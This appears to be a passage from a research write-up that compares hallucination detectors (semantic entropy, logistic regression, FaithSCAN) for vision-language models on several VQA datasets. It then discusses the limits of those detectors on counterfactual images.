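| Model | Method | HalLoc-VQA | HaloQuest | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Semantic entropy | 58.3 | 53.7 | 56.5 |
| | Logistic regression | 66.9 | 73.5 | 71.0 |
| | FaithSCAN | 75.4 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | Semantic entropy | 68.3 | 59.5 | 63.0 |
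| | Logistic regression | 73.3 | 83.4 | 59.2 |
| | FaithSCAN | 77.9 | 82.7 | 68.5 |

FaithSCAN beat semantic entropy in every case, but logistic regression did slightly better than FaithSCAN on HaloQuest with both models. So the labels may matter more than the network's design, at least on that dataset. Either classifier could also learn which types of question a model tends to get wrong. That would be useful on similar questions, but it wouldn't test whether the answer fits the picture.

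HaloQuest comes closest to the problem of counterfactual images because it includes questions with false premises, such as what colour a girl's earrings are when she isn't wearing any. But it doesn't ask the same question about two pictures where the expected answer is right for one and wrong for the other. Tong and colleagues don't describe any of their datasets as counterfactual, so FaithSCAN's results can't show whether it would catch a model confidently answering "mouse" for the picture of a horse.

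A trained detector might be able to test whether the image was used, because it has access to the image vectors as well as the answer. But when a model answers questions about ordinary images, its confident answers from prior knowledge are mostly right, so a detector trained on such data could learn to classify them as correct regardless of the image. Training on pairs of factual and counterfactual images would make this shortcut less useful. The test would also need questions that were absent from training, since the detector could otherwise learn that "microscope" is often wrong for one particular question.

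Finding enough examples would be difficult. ViLP has only 300 questions, whereas Tong and colleagues used 2,000 examples for each dataset. Visual CounterFact has 1,452 pairs of images, but models make few serious mistakes when naming the colours of its recoloured objects, so its recoloured images would supply few confident errors to learn from.
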